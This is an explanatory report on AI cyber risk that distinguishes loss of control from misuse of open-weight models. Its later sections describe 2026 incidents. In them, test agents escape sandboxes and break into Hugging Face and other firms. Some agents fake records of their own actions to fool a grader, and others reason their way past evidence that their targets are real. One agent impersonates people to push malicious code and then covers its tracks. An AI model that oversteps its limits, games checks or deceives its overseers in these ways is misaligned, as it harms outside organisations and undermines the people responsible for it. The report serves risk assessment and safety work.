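# Loss of control and misuse of open-weight models in cybersecurity risk assessment

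## The two threats and the terms needed to discuss them

AI cyber risk is the danger that an artificial intelligence (AI) system will attack computers or help someone attack them. Specialists divide it into two threats: loss of control, in which an AI system breaks into computers its operators never meant it to touch, and misuse, in which a person uses an AI model to attack someone else.

In July 2026, the AI company OpenAI lost control of some of its models while testing how well they could hack. It had put several models on isolated machines and given them a series of exercises. Some of them got onto the internet and, without being asked to, broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, because they had inferred that the answers to the exercises might be there. In its first statement on the breach, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "going to extreme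 lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal".

A criminal might download a capable model from a public website, run it on rented computers and direct it at a hospital. The model finds a weakness in the hospital's network, gets in, and helps to lock the patient records until somebody pays. This is misuse, because the model does what the criminal wants throughout. Criminals attacked hospitals long before AI could help them. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic counted attacks on individual hospitals among those that can put lives at risk. It expects AI models to make attacks of all kinds more frequent.

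Both cases count as AI cyber risk because in both a model does work that used to need a skilled intruder, and an outsider is harmed as a result. The victim may not be able to tell the two cases apart. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was published on 16 July, five days before OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face knew then that an autonomous AI system had run the whole intrusion, but not whose system it was. It named two possibilities, both of which wrongly assumed a human attacker: a commercial model that someone had jailbroken, or a freely downloadable model that had no restrictions.

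The two cases differ in who could have prevented the harm. OpenAI designed the test, chose the restrictions and controlled the machines, so it could have stopped its models. The developer of the criminal's model doesn't control the machine it runs on and can't switch it off. When the Chinese company Z.ai announced its model GLM-5.3 in August, it acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people changed or used the model after publication, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Such a developer can act before it publishes the model, but afterwards prevention is up to the hospital, which can repair its software, and the police.

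### Weights, models and agents

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model and alter it by training it further.

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests to a service and receive answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude models are closed. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights as files for anyone to download. Z.ai's download page, *GLM-5.3* (2026), at one point showed about 410,000 downloads in a month. It also listed 40 variants that people had made from the original, of which 37 were compressed and the rest had been trained further. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from an earlier model, GLM-5.2, by further training alone, and reported that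 hacking ability grew faster than it expected during that training. Anyone else with the weights can train the model further for whatever purpose they choose, if they can pay for the computing.

In April, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (2026), an Interconnects newsletter post, that besides the weights, an attacker needs software that gives the model effective tools and enough computing power to run it. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German trade-press report, put the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes and called the hardware hurdle brutal. An ordinary laptop falls well short of that, but a criminal group that can rent servers could meet it.

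The software around a language model matters because the model alone only turns text into more text. An AI agent is a model that a program has connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model outputs an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to generate the next action. This loop can run for days without human supervision, and many agents can run at the same time. Hugging Face's log of the July intrusion contained more than 17,000 events.

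Safeguards are measures that stop or detect harmful use. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, use filters to block such requests and the answers to them, monitor what customers do, and ban the worst offenders. Most of these measures run on the developer's servers, so they protect only closed models. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but further training can remove them. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 may be harder to trick with clever prompts than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards regardless.

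Safeguards also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the July intrusion with commercial models, the filters blocked them, because a file full of attack commands looks much the same whether an investigator or an intruder submits it. The staff instead did the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own computers.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets somebody do what the software ought to prevent. An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of it, and a patch is the corrected code. For example, researchers used AI to help them discover two critical vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70 per cent of websites whose server-side language is known. The vulnerabilities had gone unnoticed for more than a decade, and an attacker with an exploit for them could have taken over a website's server. Patches came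 out on 21 October 2026, but a patch protects a machine only once somebody installs it. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that governments and companies took sites offline while they installed the patches.

The term zero-day has a broad and a strict meaning. Anthropic uses it for any flaw that the software's developers did not previously know about. Greig (2026), in *Google*, an article for the security news site The Record, uses it only for flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor learns of them. Most flaws that friendly researchers find never become zero-days in this strict sense. A model can therefore have found thousands of zero-days, as Anthropic reports, even though Google's threat researchers, whom Greig quotes, see no flood of new zero-days in real attacks.

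Once a vendor has published a patch for a flaw, the flaw is called an n-day. It is publicly known, and attackers can still exploit it on any machine that hasn't been updated. Google's researchers think attackers may now find it easier to have AI study patches and announcements than to hunt for unknown flaws. They counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about two-thirds more per month.

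Each publicly disclosed vulnerability receives an identifier called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), and newspapers often chart the number of CVEs. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) rightly warned that a rise in CVEs shows that people are finding and reporting more flaws, but does not by itself show more successful attacks. An exploit is also not the same as an attack. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) gave the example of an exploit that the research group Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3, which could take files from the computer of anyone who opened a certain web page in Firefox. A real attacker would still have had to get victims to the page and then profit from the files.

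### Why developers test hacking ability with safeguards lowered

A developer needs to know how much harm a model could do before deciding how closely to guard it. To assess this, developers run offensive cyber evaluations, in which a model attempts hacking tasks and testers record how many it completes. Government institutes also run these evaluations.

The model works inside a sandbox, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as an isolated virtual computer that executes the model's actions and restricts what they can affect. A model's containment is the set of technical limits that keep it away from outside systems. Containment can be more or less strict. In the July tests, OpenAI's sandboxes gave the models no direct access to the internet but let them install software packages through an internal service.

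Many of the tests pose one narrow problem at a time. In CyberGym, a model must find a vulnerability in source code and confirm it by triggering an error, while in ExploitBench it must attack hardened software, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running in July, the model must exploit a program to retrieve a hidden answer, the "flag", and some tasks may have no known solution.

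A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses both ranges and narrow tasks, with the narrow tasks set at four levels of difficulty. Results on the two can differ because a model may manage each step of an attack but lose track over a long sequence of steps. For example, the closed model that GLM-5.2 matched on AISI's narrow tasks was more recent than the one it matched on the ranges.

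Running such tests with the safeguards turned down shows what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. The share of tasks that a model completes equals the share it attempts multiplied by the share of those attempts that succeed. A score of 20 per cent could therefore come from a model that attempts everything and succeeds one time in five, or from one that refuses three tasks out of four and succeeds at 80 per cent of the rest. If somebody gets round the second model's refusals, it would complete four times as many tasks at the same success rate. OpenAI therefore ran ExploitGym without the filters used in its public products, on models whose refusals it had reduced, to estimate what it calls maximal cyber capabilities. It uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

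Capability here means what a model can do when it tries, and propensity means how often it tries something that nobody asked for or allowed. ExploitGym does not score propensity, but OpenAI still learned something about it in July.

The method also carries a risk, because testers switch off protections just when the model is working hardest to break into systems. OpenAI's technical report on the incident concludes that the company's production guardrails would have detected the models' behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI was judging its own products after the event, but if it is right, a tester who lowers the safeguards against misuse also loses a means of noticing loss of control, and has to compensate with tighter containment and closer monitoring.

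### How the question became pressing in 2026

The dispute over publishing weights goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI withheld those of its language model GPT-2 amid warnings of extreme danger, an alarm that by the account in Interconnects came and went. In 2026 the models caught up with the warnings, at least as far as finding and exploiting software flaws is concerned. The main events fell within seven months:

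- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, which it rates above all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and restricts it to selected organisations that build or defend important software.
- 16 June: Z.ai releases GLM-5.2, in the judgement of CAISI probably the most capable open-weight model at that date.
- 11 July: OpenAI's agents, under test, gain entry to Hugging Face's servers, which the company acknowledges ten days later.
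- 28 August: Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3, two weeks after announcing the model and holding them back on account of its hacking ability.
- 21 October: emergency patches for PHP appear amid a run of serious disclosures and break-ins that security professionals name "Black October".

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic, report that defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They also judge that GLM-5.3 has ended the head start, less than five months after it began. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in saying so, but Z.ai's decision to delay releasing the weights also supports this judgement. That delay was temporary. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to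 register to use their strongest hacking models, and can keep doing so for as long as they hold the weights.

Black October does not fit neatly under either threat. The researchers who found the PHP flaws wanted them repaired, and the models they used did as they were asked. OpenAI, whose technology helped, said that to its knowledge AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The problem was the number of vulnerabilities being publicly disclosed, which passed 100,000 for the year on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). After each disclosure, attackers can exploit the flaw on any system that has not yet been patched. Patching quickly may also cause harm. Outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase, among others, that same month, and *Bugmageddon?* cites reporting that the rush to patch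 may itself have been breaking systems.

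## How loss of control differs from misuse

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside the limits set by the people responsible for it, and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI model to cause harm, and the model does what that person wants.

The people responsible for a model are those running it at the time, such as OpenAI when it tests a model or a criminal who runs a downloaded copy. A model that carries out the criminal's orders is therefore under control, even if it breaks every rule its developer trained into it.

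People may be unable to stop a system because they don't know what it is doing. OpenAI could have switched off its agents in July, but the intrusion into Hugging Face went on for four and a half days. Nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis of the summer's incidents by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank.

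*The Missing Boundary* (2026), a study of autonomous agents, defines loss of control formally. Let *s* be the state of the agent's environment, *a* the action the agent takes, *A(s)* the set of actions its operator has authorised in that state, and *Δ(s, a)* the observable change that follows. The agent is out of control if *a* lies outside *A(s)*, *Δ(s, a)* is not empty, and nothing interrupts the change. An attempt that a safeguard blocks therefore does not count as loss of control. Testers can check all three conditions from records of the environment, without relying on the model's account of its motives.

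The formula assumes that the operator has set boundaries. IST reports that in some of Anthropic's evaluations, the prompt set no boundaries on what Claude could reach and stated that it had no internet access. Claude did have access, and it entered real systems. Whether those systems lay outside *A(s)* depends on how one reads the instructions.

### Four questions to ask of an incident

Assessors can sort most incidents by asking whose goal the harmful act served, who held the weights, who could have stopped the act, and whether anyone can reverse the exposure. The table gives the usual answers, with two columns for misuse because the answers change when the weights are public.

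| | Loss of control in a developer's test | Misuse of a closed model | Misuse of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose goal does the harmful act serve? | No person's | The attacker's | The attacker's |
| Who holds the weights? | The developer | The developer | Anyone who has downloaded them |
| Who could have stopped it? | The developer, through containment and monitoring | The developer, through refusals, filters and bans; the victim, through its own defences | The developer, but only before release; after that, the victim and the police |
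| Can the exposure be reversed? | Yes: the developer can end the test and close the gap | Largely: the developer can cut off the attacker or change the service | No: copies stay in circulation |

Loss of control differs from misuse in whose goals the model's actions serve. IST judges that the agents in the summer's incidents seem to have been trying to finish their assigned task, or to appear to finish it, with no wider goal. OpenAI had set the task, but the break-in did not benefit OpenAI, because a test of hacking skill is worthless if the model goes looking for the answers.

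The remaining rows depend mostly on who has the weights, because a developer can close a customer's account but can't take back a downloaded copy. Theft would have much the same effect as publication. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that someone who stole a closed model's weights could remove its safeguards and run it unobserved. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of that kind.

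Shutting down an agent reverses the exposure without repairing the damage. It prevents the next deletion but doesn't restore a database the agent has already deleted. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open weights have "no undo button". A website can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think puts a significant barrier in the way of casual wrongdoers, but determined ones can still find a saved copy. The developer can also publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it.

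Loss of control can also happen with an open-weight model. If a company builds an agent from a downloaded model and the agent starts breaking into other firms' computers, the company is the one that can stop it, while the developer may never hear of it. The company may have unknowingly made the problem worse. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training by training it further, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

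### Three meanings of "control"

The phrase "loss of control" has different meanings in writing about the two threats. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) refers to "the loss of control inherent in open distribution". Here, the developer loses control over who runs copies of its model, for what purpose, and with what changes. Users can escape the safeguards on the developer's servers and disable watermarks, which are hidden marks that help trace a model's output.

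Developers deliberately give up control in this sense whenever they release a model openly, even one too weak to hurt anybody. This doesn't require an AI system to disobey anyone. De Gregorio is concerned with attacks by criminals and states that use models to write malware, send convincing fake emails and look for software flaws. The paper is therefore about misuse, and it is not evidence that AI agents are escaping their operators.

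Loss of control can also refer to the control that a user or tester has over a running agent. IST's *Q&A* (2026) describes this loss as models departing so far from their authorised constraints that a human operator can no longer prevent or limit unwanted outcomes. People used the term in this sense after the incidents at OpenAI, at Anthropic and in tests by the UK's AISI. IST grades such events from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* reserves Level 1 for signs seen only in research or controlled tests, and places isolated incidents in production at Level 2. IST put the summer's incidents at Level 2.

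A developer can lose control of how its agents behave while keeping control over copies of the model, or the reverse. OpenAI lost control of running agents in July but kept its weights private. Z.ai gave up control over copies of GLM-5.3 in August, and that would be true even if every copy had obeyed its user perfectly.

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" in its broadest sense, for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some of the experts they cite think this could end in human extinction, while others find that implausible. Their February report concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for such scenarios, partly because agents lost track of long tasks. OpenAI's agents have since kept up an intrusion for days, which weakens that part of the reasoning. But Hugging Face detected and contained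 the intruder with its own defences, so the incident was a loss of control over running agents and fell far short of a loss of human control over AI.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions of loss of control and found no agreement among them. Usage in other industries did not resolve the disagreement. In cybersecurity the phrase can refer to unauthorised access to personal data, usually by a human thief, and in car safety it can refer to a skid. Even two definitions negotiated by large groups of experts gave different results for a coding agent that wiped a company's database against explicit instructions. The incident met the wording of the European Union's code of practice for AI models but not that of the International AI Safety Report.

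Stix and colleagues then searched 130 works for scenarios of loss of control, found 12 concrete enough to put a cost on, and used them to propose three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction. They set the upper limit of a deviation at about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. Nothing disclosed about the summer's incidents suggests losses on that scale, so all of them would count as deviations.

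The degrees of loss of control help distinguish a runaway test from an existential catastrophe, but they are less useful for comparing the two cyber threats. Stix and colleagues say that a scenario's degree should depend on its severity and its persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt, but they use the same estimate of economic damage for both. An incident that someone stops within an hour would therefore be given the same degree as one that nobody can stop, if both did equal economic damage. Yet whether anyone can stop an incident is a large part of the difference between a closed model and an open one.

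### Each threat as a chain of factors

The expected harm from each threat can be written as a product, in which every factor is an average over a year:

*Loss of control = number of runs × propensity × chance that containment fails × harm per escape*

*Misuse = number of willing attackers × share with access to the model × success rate with the model × harm per successful attack*

A run is one attempt by an agent at a task. Propensity here is the share of runs in which the agent tries something outside its limits, and the chance that containment fails is the share of those tries that get through. For simplicity, each attacker in the misuse chain makes one attempt. The misuse chain gives the total harm from attacks that use the model. The model's marginal risk, which is the harm its release adds, is that total minus the harm the same attackers could have done with other tools.

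The factors are multiplied because a zero in any one of them makes the product zero. *The Missing Boundary* offers some experimental support for this. It analysed 1,800 trajectories, or records of an agent at work, while varying the pressure to achieve the goal, how far the agent's constraints had weakened, and whether it had an opportunity to take an unsafe action. Unauthorised effects appeared only when weakened constraints coincided with a usable opportunity, and they disappeared once the constraint was restored. A later review, *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), interprets the result as the combination of a disposition to act and an environment that permits the action. These correspond to propensity and containment failure in the chain above.

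Bengio and colleagues likewise treat propensity and the environment as separate conditions for loss of control, and they add capability as a third. The chain has no separate factor for capability because capability affects two of the existing factors. A more capable agent is more likely to escape containment and can do more once it has escaped.

A model's propensity to overstep and the chance that containment fails are hard to measure separately. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had gained access to the systems of outside organisations, or about one in 23,500. That rate is the product of the two factors. Separating them requires knowing how many runs had a live internet connection. If all of them did, Claude overstepped very rarely, but if only 60 did, it overstepped in one in ten of the runs where it could.

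Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer runs an agent 100,000 times a year. The agent tries something it shouldn't in one run out of 1,000, or 100 times a year. Containment fails in 5 per cent of those attempts, so the agent escapes five times a year. If each escape costs outsiders $200,000, the expected harm is $1 million a year.

Suppose also that the developer publishes the model and that 2,000 people want to attack someone with it. Half of them have the computing power to run it, and 10 per cent of those succeed. That makes 100 successful attacks at $100,000 each, or $10 million.

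Suppose the model becomes more capable, which doubles both its chance of getting past containment and the attackers' success rate. Separately, suppose better training halves its propensity to overstep.

| Invented scenario | Loss of control, per year | Misuse, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1 million | $10 million |
| Greater capability | $2 million | $20 million |
| Half the propensity | $0.5 million | $10 million |
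| Greater capability and half the propensity | $1 million | $20 million |

The starting figures are made up, so it doesn't matter which column is larger, but the direction of each change does not depend on them. Greater capability raises both totals. Lower propensity reduces only the harm from loss of control, because in misuse the model is doing what its user asked. In the last row, the model is both more capable and better behaved. The developer's tests are no more dangerous than before, but the harm from misuse has doubled. A model that never overstepped would reduce the harm from loss of control to zero but would still be very useful to criminals.

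In practice, the factors are less independent than in the table. According to IST, OpenAI said that earlier models gave up when they met the same obstacle in its sandbox. A more capable model may keep trying for longer. If so, capability also raises propensity, and the second row of the table understates the harm from loss of control.

Yearly averages also hide how unevenly escapes occur. If thousands of runs share one sandbox, a single gap exposes them all at once, and cooperating agents can escape through it together. An average of five escapes a year might mean several years with none and then thirty in a week. The average harm per escape is similarly uncertain. The concrete scenarios Stix and colleagues collected range from $30 billion to $550 trillion in damage, so even a tiny chance of the worst one would outweigh everything else in the calculation.

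### Where existing classifications put the two threats

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a project based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collects risks described in other classifications. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Its causal taxonomy codes each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, by intent, and by timing (before or after deployment). Each heading also has an "other" category for mixed or unclear risks.

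The coders attributed 42 per cent of the risks to AI systems and 38 per cent to humans. They judged 35 per cent intentional and 35 per cent unintentional, and placed 62 per cent after deployment and 13 per cent before it. These figures count how often authors describe each kind of risk. The repository does not record how likely or severe the risks are, so the figures don't show whether humans or AI systems cause more harm.

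A criminal's attack with a downloaded model is easy to code in this taxonomy as human, intentional and after deployment. The break-in at Hugging Face is much harder to code. An AI system carried it out, but the categories for intent and timing are unclear. Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, but they do not specify whose goal. The agents entered Hugging Face's servers as a step towards their goal, which would make the break-in intentional. But OpenAI's goal was to measure hacking ability, and it did not expect the break-in, which would make it unintentional. The timing may be both before and after deployment, because the intruders were GPT-5.6 Sol and a model that OpenAI had not yet released.

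Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the human-or-AI choice simplifies risks that arise from both together, and that developers now deploy, retrain and update models in continuous cycles. They have not tested whether independent coders would sort new risks consistently. The causal taxonomy also has a gap for cyber risk because it does not record who holds the weights. An attack through a closed service and an attack with a downloaded model get identical codes, although the developer can cut off the attacker only in the closed case.

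A second taxonomy in the repository sorts risks by the type of hazard or harm. Cyberattacks fall under malicious actors, while AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human goals fall under system safety. Dangerous capabilities, including offensive hacking, have a separate entry, which lists malicious people, misaligned systems and system failure as ways they may cause mass harm. This matches the worked example, where greater capability raises both totals.

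The International AI Safety Report uses broader categories of risk: malicious use, in which someone intentionally uses a system to cause harm; malfunctions, in which a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended; and effects on society at large, such as lost jobs. The distinction between the first two reflects whose goal the harm serves, and a policymaker can apply it without a theory of what an AI system intends.

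This classification has no obvious place for a cyberattack that an AI system starts by itself. The chapter on cyberattacks comes under malicious use, while the chapter on loss of control comes under malfunctions and covers only severe scenarios in which people may never regain control. For lesser cases of unintended behaviour, it refers readers to the chapter on reliability, which would group an agent that broke into a company with a chatbot that invented a legal precedent.

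The phrase "developer or user" is also ambiguous. When a criminal gets past a model's trained refusals, the model does what its user intends but not what its developer intended, so the attack is malicious use and, on one reading, also a malfunction. Bengio and colleagues recognise that somebody might direct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe AI systems ought to be free. They discuss this under malfunctions, although the system would be doing what that person wanted.

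The report has a section on open-weight models in its chapter on managing risk, rather than listing them among the risks. This is reasonable, since publishing weights is a decision that changes other risks. Most of the section is about misuse, but it adds that people who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, including any ability to get around monitoring, and that the original developer cannot make them install a correction.

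## AI systems that escaped their developers' limits in 2026

Most of the evidence that AI systems break into computers unprompted comes from tests that four developers and one government institute ran in 2026. In the best-documented cases, the tests ran with some safeguards turned off. OpenAI's case is the largest and began two months before the breach at Hugging Face.

### Warning signs at OpenAI

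In May, OpenAI was training several research models that it had no plans to release. It intended most of the agents to work alone, many of them without internet access. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on online files the agent couldn't open. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file used the same service to leave a note for any agent that might have it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, some of these agents had reached the internet.

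A team inside OpenAI noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. But OpenAI says the people who led the security response in July did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym tasks gained administrator rights over the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. On-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that nobody needed to stop it. The agents carried on until their traffic brought the service down on 4 July. OpenAI then revoked their access, told the software's maker about the flaw the agents had found, and rebuilt the service, which also happened to wipe the messages. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

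OpenAI could therefore have intervened in May, June or early July, before any of its agents broke into Hugging Face. It has conceded that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

### The July breach

After the restart, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym and let some of them run for days. About 95 per cent of the agents that took part in the breach ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable scale.

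The fullest account of their behaviour is Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Redwood, an AI safety organisation, produced it with METR, which evaluates AI models independently of the companies that build them. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, working from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board.

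On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task posted a request for help where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, and one agent issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. They used signals such as "hold" and "veto" to avoid spoiling each other's efforts. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Coordination still often failed, and agents complained that others ignored their requests to wait.

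The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters. They ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging, along with a limited amount of private data, some of which they copied to public pages on the site. One agent altered a private code repository and submitted the change for approval, but nobody adopted it. Agents also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and stored files in someone's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name.

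Early on 12 July, a large group of agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Redwood Research and METR think an outside process killed them but could not establish which. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer the next day to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

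OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face breach because its agents had also attacked OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, some of them gained administrator control of a research cluster, and a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after it was breached. OpenAI stopped the evaluation, disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, and by 25 July had halted all training and use of the research model. Its staff also had to rebuild the cluster and remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or its customers' data, and has since tightened the isolation and monitoring of its tests.

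### What the agents were trying to achieve

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that reasoned longer about a task were also more likely to end up on the board. Most of the trouble therefore came from agents that OpenAI had given large budgets to work on problems that may have had no solution.

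The investigators found that within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained the answer. Many of them attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how this grader worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's first statement had explained the break-in as a search for solutions.

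The investigators had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the grader and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' attempts. About 60 were motivated mainly by the grader and about 30 by solutions or other attempts. The agents misunderstood the grader. OpenAI's version checked only the answer, so they could have received full marks by submitting what they already had.

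The agents knew that the attack was outside their task, and the investigators found none that had mistaken it for part of the exercise. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in. Some agents left after describing the intrusion as unethical, and one vetoed another's plan to email the owner of a dataset because it amounted to tricking a real person. No agent tried to warn a human, and the investigators found at most six that considered it.

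The agents also worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain entries that an agent faked. The fakes that the investigators found were small and obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning was about deceiving the automated grader, very rarely about deceiving people. Some agents ruined their own chances of succeeding at their task to gather information that might help others cheat.

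The way OpenAI trained the model may partly explain its behavior. When OpenAI's researchers reviewed the training records, they found that training had sometimes rewarded such conduct. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. Another had to set the time on a post on a test website that offered no way to do so. It took control of the machine to change the time and was also rewarded. Over one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings and shared data with agents they were supposed to be isolated from.

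OpenAI concludes only that this training may have contributed, and no outsider has checked that conclusion. The METR and Redwood inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI set the period the inquiry covered and could remove confidential details, although the investigators say they flagged every important removal. The investigators could not run the research model. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse transcripts that were too long for people to read. They warn that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

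### Incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three cases in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. A further search in August found a fourth case, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

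The same outside firm, Irregular, had built all four tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation and instructed to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude did not have to exploit previously unknown flaws to reach the internet, because a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

| Claude model | What it did to outsiders | How its reasoning treated the target |
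|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials and user data from a company and deleted records | Recognised the company as real and carried on |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly described it as simulated |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | First took it for a copy of the internet, later recognised it as real and stopped |
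| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this case in depth |

In July, Anthropic judged these incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). It thought Claude had attacked real targets because Claude believed they were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

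The change of mind is based largely on experiments with Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the July transcript after editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed separate copies of the model the same computer output without the preceding history, and they were much more likely to conclude that it came from a real system. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task.

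The belief in a simulation therefore does little to excuse Mythos 5's actions, and it doesn't excuse those of Opus 4.7, which had assumed that a real company was a fair target because it shared a name with the fictional one. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it usually continued the attack in Anthropic's reruns.

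On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a milder but broader set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal. Meta and Google have also confirmed break-ins during tests. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

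### The UK institute's test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in late July, when the institute compared two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had arranged for the developers' filters to be off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

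In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, then posed as several invented people to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

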